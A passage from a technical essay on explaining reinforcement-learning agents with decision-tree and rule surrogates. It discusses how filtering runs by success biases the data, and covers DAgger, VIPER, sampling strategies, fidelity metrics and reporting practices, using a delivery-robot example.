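The weights raise the share of wet floors in the data from 2.2% back to 10%, which is enough for the wet-floor split to survive pruning with the earlier penalty of 0.05 per leaf. They also correct a stochastic agent's action frequencies. In the example with a and b, weights of 2.5 for a and 1.11 for b change the retained shares of 40% and 60% back to 60% and 40%.

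Q is hard to estimate. Every retained pair comes from a successful run, so an estimate from the retained data alone would be 1 everywhere. The agent's value estimates could help, but they usually predict discounted reward rather than the chance of success, and they can be wrong. With a simulator, the engineer can restart the agent from a retained state, force the recorded action, and count how often the run succeeds. If Q is 0.2, 100 restarts give an estimate with a standard error of 0.04, so the weight could easily come out as 4 or 6 instead of 5. If Q is 0.01, there is a 37% chance that all 100 restarts fail. But an engineer who can restart the agent can usually also record new runs without a filter, which is simpler. This makes weighting mostly useful to someone who has inherited filtered data along with reasonable estimates of Q.

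Even with the right Q, weighting makes small samples noisier. In 100 runs, we expect two wet-floor pairs to pass the filter, and each counts as five. The weighted count of wet floors averages 10, which is correct, but its standard deviation is about 7, compared with 3 in an unfiltered log. For rare states, weighting increases the standard deviation by a factor of roughly 1/√Q, or 10 if Q is 0.01.

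Weighting can't restore a state that has no retained pairs, because there is nothing to weight. If the agent never succeeds from a state, Q is zero there and the weight is undefined.

Weighting also does not change the recorded outcomes. Counting each of the robot's 20 successful detours five times gives 100 successes and no failures, so the weighted data still make the detour look safer than it is.

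### Letting the surrogate choose the states

An engineer who can query the agent has to choose which states to query it in. New unfiltered runs restore everything that a success filter removed, but they still leave out states that a competent agent avoids. After a single mistake, a surrogate fitted to these runs may enter such states, where it has no training data.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell addressed this problem with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They wanted a program to imitate an expert, such as a person steering a car in a racing game or a planning program playing Super Mario Bros. When the aim is to explain an agent, the agent takes the place of the expert and the surrogate is the program that imitates it:

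1. Run the agent, log its states and actions, and fit a first surrogate.
2. Run the surrogate in the environment and record the states it reaches.
3. Query the agent for its action in each of these states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and refit the surrogate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the surrogate that does best in validation.

The surrogate determines which states enter the dataset, and the agent provides every label. If the surrogate makes a wrong turn, the states that follow are added with the actions the agent would take in them, and the wrong turn itself is not recorded as an example to copy.

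In early rounds, the agent can share control. The formula in *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) for the policy that collects the data in round t is:

π_t = β_t × π* + (1 − β_t) × π̂_t

Here π* is the expert, π̂_t is the current imitator, and β_t is the expert's share of control. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the condition that the average of β_t over all rounds must approach zero, so that the imitator eventually chooses nearly all the actions. Sharing control at first keeps a poor early imitator from filling the dataset with states that later imitators never reach.

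In the robot example, if the engineer starts with the 902 pairs from successful runs and the same penalty of 0.05 per leaf, the first surrogate always takes the short route. In 1,000 runs, it reaches the fork on a dry floor about 900 times and on a wet floor about 100 times. When queried, the agent chooses the detour on every wet floor. The dataset now has 1,902 pairs from the fork, of which 120 (6.3%) have a wet floor. That is above the 5% needed to keep the wet-floor split, so one round is enough to recover the rule.

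The surrogate has also driven onto the wet stretch of the short route, where the agent never goes. The engineer can query the agent there too and learn, for example, whether it would slow down or turn back. They shouldn't filter the surrogate's runs by success, because many of them will fail in these states.

The guarantee that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell prove covers performance only in the states that the imitator reaches. As the surrogate improves, its runs look more like the agent's, so later rounds add fewer unfamiliar states. If the agent enters a region in 0.5% of its trajectories, an accurate surrogate will enter it about as rarely. If two rules lead to the same actions throughout the available levels, as in the CoinRun training levels, DAgger can't distinguish them, so the engineer would need to change the levels.

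### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger in its basic form treats every disagreement with the agent as equally serious. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, changed this in a method called VIPER. They wanted decision trees that software could check for safety, which is very hard to do with a neural network. VIPER gives each state the weight

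V(s) − min Q(s,a)

where the minimum is over all actions, and V and Q are expected future rewards. If the agent always takes the best action, V(s) is the highest of the Q values, so the weight is the gap between the best and the worst action.

In each round, VIPER runs the current tree, labels each state it reaches with the action the agent would take there, and adds these pairs to the dataset, as DAgger does. It then samples pairs from the dataset with probability proportional to their weights and fits a new tree to them. VIPER computes the weights from the agent's Q-function or, if the agent has none, from the logarithm of its action probabilities. After the last round, it returns the tree that did best in cross-validation.

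In the earlier example, VIPER gives the routine decision a weight of 0.01 and the emergency a weight of 0.30. These weights raise the emergency's share of the data from 5% to about 61% (0.015/0.0245), whereas the success filter cut it to 1.6%.

The weighting also improves the theoretical guarantee. For a run of T steps, DAgger's bound on the lost reward is roughly u × T × ε, where ε is the surrogate's average training loss and u is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose. When an agent balances a pole, one bad push can lose all later reward, so u can be as large as T and the bound grows with T². If the training loss accounts for the reward lost through each mistake, u drops out of the bound. Bastani and colleagues prove this for a version of the method with a convex loss. Fitting decision trees doesn't meet that condition, so VIPER itself is a heuristic.

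In practice, it gave much smaller trees than DAgger. On Atari Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, they recorded the smallest tree that reached each score:

| Score | VIPER, nodes | DAgger, nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

On a pole-balancing task, a decision tree with three nodes (one question and two actions) earned the maximum reward. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree needed 9,757 nodes and still earned slightly less than the original network (4,014 compared with 4,189). Few people could read a tree with even hundreds of nodes as an explanation, though software can check one.

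VIPER's weights also favour a surrogate that performs well over one that describes the agent accurately. Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which an agent walks along a chain of states to a reward. A surrogate that always goes left matches the agent almost everywhere but makes one crucial mistake and earns nothing. A surrogate that always goes right differs from the agent in a large share of states but earns nearly as much by reaching a different reward. VIPER's loss is lower for the surrogate that goes right. This suits someone who wants a controller, but it would mislead a reader about what the agent does.

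VIPER's weighting is also a problem for anyone looking for the agent's faults. With exact values, if the agent takes the worst available action in a state, V(s) equals the minimum of Q(s,a), so the weight is zero and VIPER ignores that state. It does so because a surrogate can't do any harm there by choosing differently. With the agent's own value estimates, the weight reflects the network's estimate of how much the choice matters, which may be wrong.

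Even a tree with a perfect score can behave differently from the agent. In a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that scored the maximum of 250 in tests. A verification program then found that the paddle could oscillate and miss the ball if the ball started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not make this mistake. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding a safer action for that situation. To make the tree explain the agent correctly, they would have had to add the action the agent takes there.

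### Seven control tasks and three sources of states

Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, compared three ways of choosing states. In their earlier work, fitting trees to an agent's logged runs had succeeded on some control tasks and failed on others. They suspected that successful runs contain far too many records of some states and none of others. For example, an agent that balances a pole produces thousands of nearly identical records of an upright pole, but its runs leave out many physically reachable states that it has learned to avoid.

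They trained agents on seven tasks and gave each method 30,000 (state, action) pairs per tree:

- Episode sampling takes all 30,000 pairs from the agent's own runs.
- Box sampling first runs the agent to find the range of each variable. It extends each range at both ends by 1.5 times the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, without exceeding the environment's limits. It then draws random points from this box and queries the agent at each one.
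- Iterative sampling starts with 20,000 pairs from the agent's runs. In each of ten rounds, it runs the best tree so far, takes 1,000 of the states that the tree reached, and adds them with the agent's actions.

Iterative sampling is very close to DAgger. Adding only the states where the tree and the agent disagreed made no noticeable difference to performance.

They fitted two kinds of tree. An axis-parallel tree checks one variable at a time, such as whether the speed is above a threshold. An oblique tree compares a weighted sum of all the variables with a threshold, so it can represent slanted boundaries with fewer splits. They tried every depth from 1 to 10, repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, and measured each tree's average return over 100 test runs. They fitted oblique trees ten at a time and kept the one with the highest return.

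The table gives the smallest depth at which the trees solved each task, meaning that their average return reached a set threshold. Depth is the largest number of questions between the top of the tree and an action.

| Task | Episodes, axis-parallel | Episodes, oblique | Box, oblique | Iterative, axis-parallel | Iterative, oblique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | 1 | 10+ | 1 | 1 |
| CartPole | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
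| CartPole-SwingUp | 10+ | 10+ | 10+ | 10+ | 7 |
| LunarLander | 10+ | 10+ | 2 | 10+ | 2 |
| MountainCar | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 1 | 1 | 1 (unstable) | 1 | 1 |
| Pendulum | 10+ | 9 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Sum | 38+ | 37+ | 35+ | 35+ | 18 |

"10+" means that no tree up to depth 10 reached the threshold. The sums count each 10+ as 10, so they understate the difficulty, though Engelhardt and colleagues caution that a tree marked 10+ may have missed the threshold only narrowly. Even so, iterative sampling with oblique trees clearly did best, as the only combination that solved all seven tasks and with about half the total depth of the others.

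The difference is largest in LunarLander. Trees trained on 30,000 pairs from the agent's own runs could not land the spacecraft reliably even with ten levels of questions, while trees trained on states from the box or from the trees' own runs could do so with two. The agent and the type of tree were the same in all three cases, so the difference comes from which states were in the training data.

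Pendulum suggests how this happens. A good agent swings the pendulum upright quickly and holds it there for the rest of the run. The first tree was trained almost entirely on these near-perfect runs, and it chose the wrong actions everywhere else. When the tree let the pendulum swing through unfamiliar positions, iterative sampling added those positions to the training data, paired with the actions the agent would take there. Engelhardt and colleagues say they have no direct proof of this explanation, but returns generally rose most in the first few rounds, when the new states were furthest from the agent's usual ones.

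Better states helped much less when each condition in the tree could test only one variable. For these axis-parallel trees, iterative sampling lowered the sum only from 38+ to 35+, and all of the improvement came from Pendulum. This is awkward for explanation, because the trees that gained more use oblique conditions, which are harder to read. The depth-1 tree for MountainCar, for example, tests whether 0.3072 × position − 34.55 × velocity is at most −0.1461. The LunarLander tree has only three such conditions, but each combines up to eight variables.

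The experiment varied the source of the states but did not test a success filter, because episode sampling kept all the agent's runs. The agents were good at most of these tasks, so training had already removed many states from their runs. A filter would presumably have removed more, but these results don't show how many or whether the trees would have been worse. The comparison also scored the trees on performance, so it doesn't directly show which source gives the most faithful rules.

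Engelhardt and colleagues also tried saving states that the agent had visited during training, when it still made many mistakes, and labelling them with the fully trained agent's actions, but the resulting trees were not successful. The new labels avoid describing mistakes that the agent no longer makes, and the saved states should include plenty of unfavourable ones. One possible reason for the failure is that a half-trained network and a shallow tree make different mistakes, so the agent's early failures don't cover the states that the tree reaches.

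Iterative sampling took about ten times as long as episode sampling, mostly because the trees had to run in the environment many times. On Acrobot, a complete run over all depths took 1,189 seconds, compared with 125 for episode sampling. Both iterative and box sampling need query access, while episode sampling works with old logs.

### When random states mislead

Box sampling needed only depth 2 on LunarLander but failed on Acrobot, which every other method solved with a single question. Acrobot's state includes the cosine and sine of each of the arm's joint angles. The squares of an angle's cosine and sine always add up to 1, so drawing the two values independently can produce a cosine of 0.9 and a sine of 0.9, which no angle has. The agent's network still returns an action for this input, and the tree uses up questions to reproduce that action.

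Engelhardt and colleagues warn that box sampling may query the agent in states that can't occur, and they developed iterative sampling largely for this reason. For Pendulum, they avoided the problem by drawing the angle first and then calculating its cosine and sine. They don't diagnose the Acrobot failure, so impossible states are a likely explanation for it but not an established one.

They do explain MountainCar, where box sampling needed depth 5 and iterative sampling needed only 1. The state has only two variables, position and velocity, so they could map the agent's action at every point. The map was needlessly complicated, with patches where the agent would not accelerate at all and an area at the right-hand end of the track where it would accelerate right while the car was moving fast to the left. The agent never visited these areas in its runs. A car could hardly get into the right-hand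 area, because the run ends at the flag on that side, so there is no higher slope to roll back from.

A tree fitted to the agent's runs can leave out these areas and use a simple rule for the states that occur. A tree fitted to random points has to represent these areas too, which uses up its few splits and makes it worse at driving the car. It may still copy the network's output more accurately over the whole box.

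### Rules for states the agent never visits

In MountainCar, it is unclear whether the agent has meaningful rules for states it never visits. A policy network gives an output for any input of the right size, but training adjusts the network only in response to states the agent encounters. Its outputs for other states are side effects of those adjustments and may follow no pattern that a short rule could express.

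In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested how well trained agents make decisions outside the states they usually visit. They distinguished three kinds of state: on-policy states, which the agent reaches by acting as it normally does; off-policy states, which other behaviour could reach; and unreachable states. They found that trained networks made poor decisions in states that differed only slightly from on-policy ones, even though nobody had chosen those states to make the networks fail.

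This result means that an engineer can't assume the agent's usual strategy continues just beyond its usual path. A surrogate fitted only to on-policy states has that assumption built in, because it extends its rules to every state. The result doesn't prove that the agent's actions off the usual path are arbitrary, since a poor decision can still follow a rule.

How the agent trained also matters. *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that an agent trained to act well only in the states on its best path is likely to rely on coincidences among them. If the background colour happens to correlate with the right action on that path, the network may respond to the colour. Training in more of the reachable states breaks such coincidences, so the agent is more likely to learn sensible rules for states away from its usual path.

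How an engineer should treat an unvisited state depends on why it is missing. If the delivery robot tried the wet short route during training and then gave it up, its network has had feedback there, so its action probably reflects something it learned, although later training may have overwritten it. If a state was never part of training but a push or a sensor fault could lead to it, the agent's action there matters even if it is arbitrary, because the agent will take it if it gets there. It would then be useful to find that the agent's actions in that region follow no simple pattern. If a state is impossible, the network's output there doesn't correspond to any behaviour, and rules about it only make the explanation longer.

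Engineers would help readers by recording where the evidence for each rule came from. In a decision tree, a rule based on 500 visits by the agent can look identical to one based on 500 queries in states it has never entered.

### New states close to the agent's path

Several methods compromise between the agent's own runs and random points. The simplest is to disturb the agent while it runs. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) did this in *GANterfactual-RL* to train an image generator that shows how a game screen would have to change for the agent to act differently. During data collection, the agent took a random action 20% of the time. They kept only the pairs in which the agent had chosen the action itself, then removed duplicates and balanced the actions.

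The random actions are left out of the dataset because recording them as the agent's choices would make the labels noisy. They only move the agent to new states, and every label is an action the agent chose. Combining this method with a success filter would be a mistake, because the filter would remove the runs in which the agent failed to recover from a random action.

To test these data preparation steps, Huber and colleagues trained a second generator for one Pac-Man agent without any of them. The agent chose the intended action on 59% of the screens generated with the steps and 45% of those generated without them. They tested both generators on data prepared with the steps, which may have favoured the generator trained on such data. They did not measure the effect of each step separately, so the random actions may have contributed little compared with balancing.

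Random actions seldom take an agent far from its usual path. If an agent has five possible actions and picks one at random 20% of the time, it has a 4% chance of taking a particular wrong action at each step. If reaching a state requires three particular wrong actions in a row, the chance of reaching it is about 1 in 16,000 per attempt. After a single random step, a competent agent usually returns to its path.

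*ORCAID* creates new states with noise instead of random actions. It runs the agent and groups the visited states into clusters of similar states. It then picks a cluster uniformly at random, takes its centre, adds a small random amount to each continuous variable, and queries the agent for its action in the resulting state. Because each cluster is equally likely to be picked, thousands of records of an upright pole no longer outweigh everything else. A rare situation is sampled more often only if it has its own cluster, and a success filter applied beforehand could remove all the states that would have formed that cluster. Like box sampling, adding noise can create impossible states, but these stay closer to real ones.

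The method then continues with DAgger rounds, keeping the states where the surrogate and the agent differ significantly. Its designers removed or changed one part at a time to test what each contributes. The table gives the surrogate's reward as a percentage of the agent's, for a swimming robot and for Pendulum, at the depths the designers chose for each.

| Version | Swimmer, depth 2 | Pendulum, depth 3 |
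|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 90 | 92 |
| No DAgger rounds | 72 | 92 |
| Only five clusters | 70 | 68 |
| A third of the noise | 89 | 90 |

Having enough clusters mattered in both tasks, but the amount of noise hardly did. DAgger mattered only for the swimmer, which has the more complicated state. In Pendulum, the clusters and noise apparently covered the important states already. The designers rejected random sampling of the whole state space because the number of samples needed grows too quickly with the number of variables. With ten points per variable, two variables need 100 combinations and eight need 100 million.

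Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) take another approach in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*. They interrupt the agent at a random moment and let an exploratory policy steer it somewhere unusual for a fixed number of steps. The agent then takes over again, and people watch a video of what it does. Because every step uses a valid action, the agent can only end up in states that are reachable in that environment. Viewers also see what happens next, whereas querying the agent on a single state gives only one action.

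They tested this in a grid with four connected rooms. The agent had learned to reach the goal from one room, and it typically failed when it started in a certain other room. Participants watched ten videos and then had to choose which of three continuations from the unfamiliar room showed the same agent. Ten people saw each kind of video:

| Videos | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random runs from the usual room | 4% |
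| Runs from the usual room containing the agent's most decisive moments | 15% |
| Runs that the exploratory policy had diverted | 36% |

Guessing would have given 33%, so even the diverted runs barely helped people recognise the agent. But people who saw only runs from the usual room did much worse than chance. Those runs never showed the agent in the unfamiliar room, and one of the wrong answers showed a policy that always succeeded there. Participants may well have expected an agent that did well in every video to do well in the unfamiliar room too.

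In a second test, participants predicted whether an agent would succeed from a given starting point. Those who had seen diverted runs were right 69% of the time, compared with 63% and 64% for the other two groups, and the difference was not statistically significant. Frost and colleagues could program an exploratory policy that reached every part of the grid because the grid was so small. In a larger environment, the engineer would first have to train a policy to explore, and people would see only the missing states that this policy reached.

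## Testing an explanation built from selected runs

Engineers usually test rules on runs that the learning algorithm didn't see, which shows whether the rules fit other runs of the same kind. But if they filter the runs by success before setting some aside for testing, the test runs are all successes too. Rules that are wrong only where the agent tends to fail will pass the test.

### One surrogate with five fidelity scores

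The delivery robot's pruned surrogate, which always takes the short route, shows how much fidelity depends on the choice of test runs. In 1,000 runs, we expect 98 failures, 18 on dry floors and 80 on wet ones.

| Where the engineer measures | Decisions at the fork | Matches | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 902 | 882 | 97.8% |
| All runs | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Failed runs | 98 | 18 | 18.4% |
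| Dry floors | 900 | 900 | 100% |
| Wet floors | 100 | 0 | 0% |

With runs of equal length, the success filter multiplies a region's share of the data by V/P(success). If a surrogate is wrong only in that region, the filter multiplies its error rate by the same factor. If V is zero, the surrogate scores 100% on successful runs however often the agent enters the region. Testing on more successful runs makes the 97.8% estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 90%.

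If the agent is stochastic, testing only on successful runs can even favour the wrong surrogate. The agent that takes action a 60% of the time took b in 60% of its successes. A surrogate that always predicts a therefore matches 60% of all records but only 40% of those from successful runs. These figures are reversed for a surrogate that always predicts b, so an engineer who compared the two only on successful runs would choose the one that predicts b.

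Readers can calculate a range for fidelity on all the data if they know how much the filter removed. Suppose it removed a share f of the (state, action) pairs, and fidelity on the rest is F. Fidelity on the removed pairs could be anything from 0 to 1, so overall fidelity lies between (1 − f) × F and (1 − f) × F + f. For the robot, this range is 88.2% to 98%. For an agent that fails half the time, 97.8% fidelity on successes could mean anything from 48.9% to 98.9% overall.

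Discarding rare states can also raise fidelity without any filtering by return. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) cluster the states in which an agent took each action and write a condition for each cluster. Averaged over three control tasks and a telecom simulation, the resulting rules matched the agent's action 63.1% of the time when built from every state and 67.4% when built from only the most frequent states, which made up 70% of each cluster. They conclude that the infrequent states were probably outliers.

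Another possible explanation is that the rare states were good records that the method handled badly. The method includes a feature in a condition only if it has the same value in every state used from the cluster, so one rare state can remove a feature that is informative about all the others. The higher score doesn't show which explanation is right, because rare states have little weight in the average.

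### When the surrogate does better than the agent

An engineer could instead let the surrogate act in the environment and compare its return with the agent's. Engelhardt and colleagues use this comparison as their main measure and describe it as fidelity in the regions that matter for solving the task. But a tree that really gets a higher return than the agent must act differently from it somewhere, and the oblique trees from their iterative method equalled or beat the agent in six of the seven tasks, including a tie in CartPole at the maximum of 500.

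Engelhardt and colleagues suggest that shallow trees did better than the agent because they were too simple to copy its mistakes. In the version of MountainCar with continuous actions, the agent's average return was 93.46. A tree of depth 1 earned 94.22, a tree of depth 2 earned 93.65, and the returns of deeper trees moved slowly towards the agent's. If they are right, the return fell with depth because the deeper trees described the slightly imperfect agent more accurately.

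Return and fidelity can also rank explanations in opposite orders. Terra and colleagues compared their method with an older one, APE, in LunarLander. Neither method's rules described the agent well. APE's rules matched the agent slightly more often (42.8% of the time, compared with 41.4%), but the new method's rules lost only about half as many points in the environment.

Choosing the surrogate with the highest return adds a second selection to the success filter. At each depth, the iterative method fits 110 trees (ten in each of 11 rounds, including the initial round) and keeps the one with the highest return. VIPER keeps the tree that does best in cross-validation, which has the same effect if trees are scored by return.

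Suppose the robot's engineer has two candidate surrogates, one with both true rules and one that always takes the short route. The faithful one succeeds 90.2% of the time, like the robot. Nobody has seen the robot take the short route on a wet floor, so imagine two possibilities:

- If the short route works half the time on wet floors, the one-rule surrogate succeeds in 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 93.2% of runs, and the engineer chooses it.
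- If the short route never works on wet floors, the one-rule surrogate succeeds in 88.2% of runs, and the engineer chooses the faithful one.

The robot behaves the same way in both cases. The engineer's choice depends on which route is better, so this method tends to reject a surrogate for reproducing the agent's mistakes.

The chosen tree's score is also partly due to luck. If all 110 trees were equally good, the best average would still be about 2.5 standard errors above the true return, so the engineer should run the chosen tree again before reporting its return.

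Return is still useful for detecting rare disagreements with serious consequences, like those of the Mario rules that fitted the log but played badly. For this purpose, a surrogate that earns much more than the agent is as concerning as one that earns much less. It also helps to start both from the same situations and count how often one succeeds where the other fails, because two policies can each succeed 90% of the time but fail in completely different situations.

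### What the activation rate leaves out

For an action a, the activation rate that Veronese and colleagues use to score their warehouse rules is:

activation rate = (steps where the agent took a and the rules produce a) / (steps where the agent took a)

In the warehouse, two agents move on an 11-by-10 grid with 32 shelves, two of which are due for delivery at any time. Each agent can go forward, turn left, turn right or load, and sees only the cells within three steps of it. Veronese and colleagues learned new rules at several points during training and repeated the procedure with ten random seeds. The activation rate of the complete rule set rose from about 8% at the start to almost 30% by the end.

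The 30% figure is hard to judge because the paper defines the rate for a complete rule set as the sum of the rates for its actions. With four actions, a perfect rule set would score 400%, and 30% would mean an average of less than 8% per action. If the published figure is an average instead, the rules miss about 70% of the uses of a typical action. The paper also allows a sum over individual rules, which counts a step twice if two rules for the same action apply.

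The rates for single actions are easier to interpret. Loading became much more predictable during training, while the rates for movement hardly changed. Veronese and colleagues point out that an agent can replace one movement with others, such as a right turn with three left turns, but no other action can replace loading.

They also tested a game in which an adversary tries to reach a target that two other agents protect. The adversary's activation rates for moving up and down fell to zero during training, as it began to move almost entirely sideways. The learner probably had too few vertical moves left to form a rule about them. This measure has the advantage of reporting each action separately, since a single fidelity figure would hardly have changed.

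The main problem is still that rules without conditions get a perfect activation rate. Four such rules, one for each warehouse action, would all score 100% without describing when the agent takes each action. ILASP's excluded statements discourage such rules during learning, but the activation rate doesn't penalise them.

To correct this, an engineer can also report precision, the share of steps where the agent took action a out of all the steps where the rules produce a. If the robot's only rule is "take the detour", the activation rate for detours is 100%, but the precision is 10%.

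The study doesn't describe filtering runs by return. Its rules come from ordinary evaluation runs, unlike those in the earlier paper on macro-actions. But the warehouse rules it prints as an example come from the best of the ten seeds, so readers see a favourable case.

Veronese and colleagues also applied the rules to runs from other settings, which few tests of surrogates do. They used warehouses with only one shelf due at a time, and larger ones with 80 shelves. Activation rates generally fell, especially in the larger warehouses, but the rate for loading stayed fairly high. In the adversary game, moving the landmarks closer together or further apart made less difference. These tests can expose rules that work only in familiar states, if the runs come from the agent the rules describe. If a new agent was trained for each setting, a lower rate might only show that the two agents behave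 differently.

Another of their tests measures how much each feature matters by randomly changing its values in the rules. Changing the other agent's position had the least effect, and they suggest that this feature could probably be dropped. Dropping features on this basis seems risky to me as a general procedure, because another agent's position may matter mainly when the two are about to collide, and such steps could be too rare to affect the average.

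### Checking one decision without a surrogate

An engineer who can query the agent can explain a single decision without a surrogate. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) explains a decision by querying the agent for its actions in similar states. Each state is described by a few variables, such as a taxi's position and its passenger's location. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical variables, plus 1 for each non-numerical variable that differs.

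The search starts from the state in question and queries the agent in every state one unit away. Wherever the action is the same, it continues to that state's neighbours. Wherever the action differs, it records the state and goes no further. This produces two results:

- The robustness region is the connected set of states around the original in which the agent takes the same action.
- The minimal counterfactuals are the nearest states in which it takes a different one.

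In a small taxi game, a trained agent standing next to its passenger chose to pick the passenger up. The robustness region for this state had three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action. For another state, where the agent was driving south towards its passenger, the region had 125 states.

A small region can therefore reflect a decision that needs precision. In a gridworld, Elashkin and Grumberg found a move forward whose region contained only two states and called it brittle. The region's size alone doesn't justify that label, because turning may be equally sensible in the neighbouring states. An engineer also has to check whether the alternative actions make sense.

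For the delivery robot, one query is enough to expose the missing rule. The engineer takes a state with a dry floor, changes "dry" to "wet", and sees the agent switch to the detour. This works even if the dataset contains no wet floors.

The answers come from the agent itself, so they are exact, but the method requires a deterministic agent and discrete variables. Large regions take many queries, and some states in them may be impossible in practice. The engineer also has to choose the starting states. If these all come from successful runs, failures far from those runs could go unexamined, so some should come from failed runs or from rules with few examples.

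### What people infer from selected clips

Studies of video summaries suggest that people don't correct for what a selection leaves out. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) showed 40 people short clips of Pac-Man agents and asked which of two agents should play on their behalf. One set of clips showed important moments, where the agent's value estimates for its best and worst actions were furthest apart. The other sets showed random moments or the start of the agent's play.

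People chose the better agent most often after watching the important moments. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest, which should have been the easiest pair to tell apart, perhaps because the strongest agent took more risks early on. So selection can help viewers, depending on how the clips are chosen. In a second experiment with more varied clips, people often identified the weakest agent because they had seen a ghost catch it, in a clip that a success filter could have removed.

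People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. For the pair of agents of intermediate difficulty, people were more accurate with important moments than with random ones, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what is missing.

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compared more kinds of selection, using three agents that played Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river. They measured how far 77 people's answers were from the agents' real performance, on a scale from 0 (a match) to 1. When people judged how much help the best agent needed, the distance was 0.31 after clips of only its most favourable moments, 0.40 after clips of only its least favourable ones, and 0.04 after clips of a mixture of common and rare situations.

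No method of selecting clips helped people judge every agent accurately. They misjudged the overall ability of one water-averse agent by a wide margin, whichever clips they saw. The type of clip had no significant overall effect on people's confidence.

Both studies used videos rather than rules, and neither filtered whole runs by success, so they are only indirect evidence about surrogates. They still suggest that engineers should state what is missing instead of expecting readers to notice.

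### What to report with the rules

For the robot's one-rule surrogate, fitted to successful runs, a useful report could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Filter | Kept only runs that ended in a delivery |
| Discarded | 98 of 1,000 runs |
| Fidelity on successful runs | 97.8% |
| Fidelity on failed runs | 18.4% |
| Fidelity where the surrogate goes | 90% at the fork; the wet stretch of the short route needs separate queries |
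| Evidence for the rule | 902 records from 902 runs, with 20 exceptions |
| Regions without data | The wet stretch of the short route |
| Direct query | Changing the floor from dry to wet changes the action to the detour |

If runs differ in length, the engineer should report the share of (state, action) pairs discarded as well as the share of runs. The engineer can measure the surrogate's fidelity on failed runs from the old logs alone, but measuring it in the states that the surrogate reaches requires running the surrogate and querying the agent for its actions there, as in DAgger.

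The results for each rule should include the number of test records and the number of separate runs they came from, because a perfect match on a few records is weak evidence. If a rule matches the agent in 20 out of 20 independent test records, its true error rate in similar situations could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it matches in two out of two, the error rate could be as high as 78%.

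Marking regions without data takes some extra work because most surrogates return an action for every input. Terra and colleagues count the recorded states that match none of their conditions and assign each one the action of the nearest condition. In the LunarLander comparison, an average of 17.2% of states matched no condition. Guessing is reasonable for a controller that always has to act, but in an explanation the engineer should label these actions as guesses.

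Someone who has only the successful runs and no access to the agent can't complete most of this table. They can still describe the filter, count the records behind each rule and, if they know how much data is missing, calculate the range for overall fidelity.
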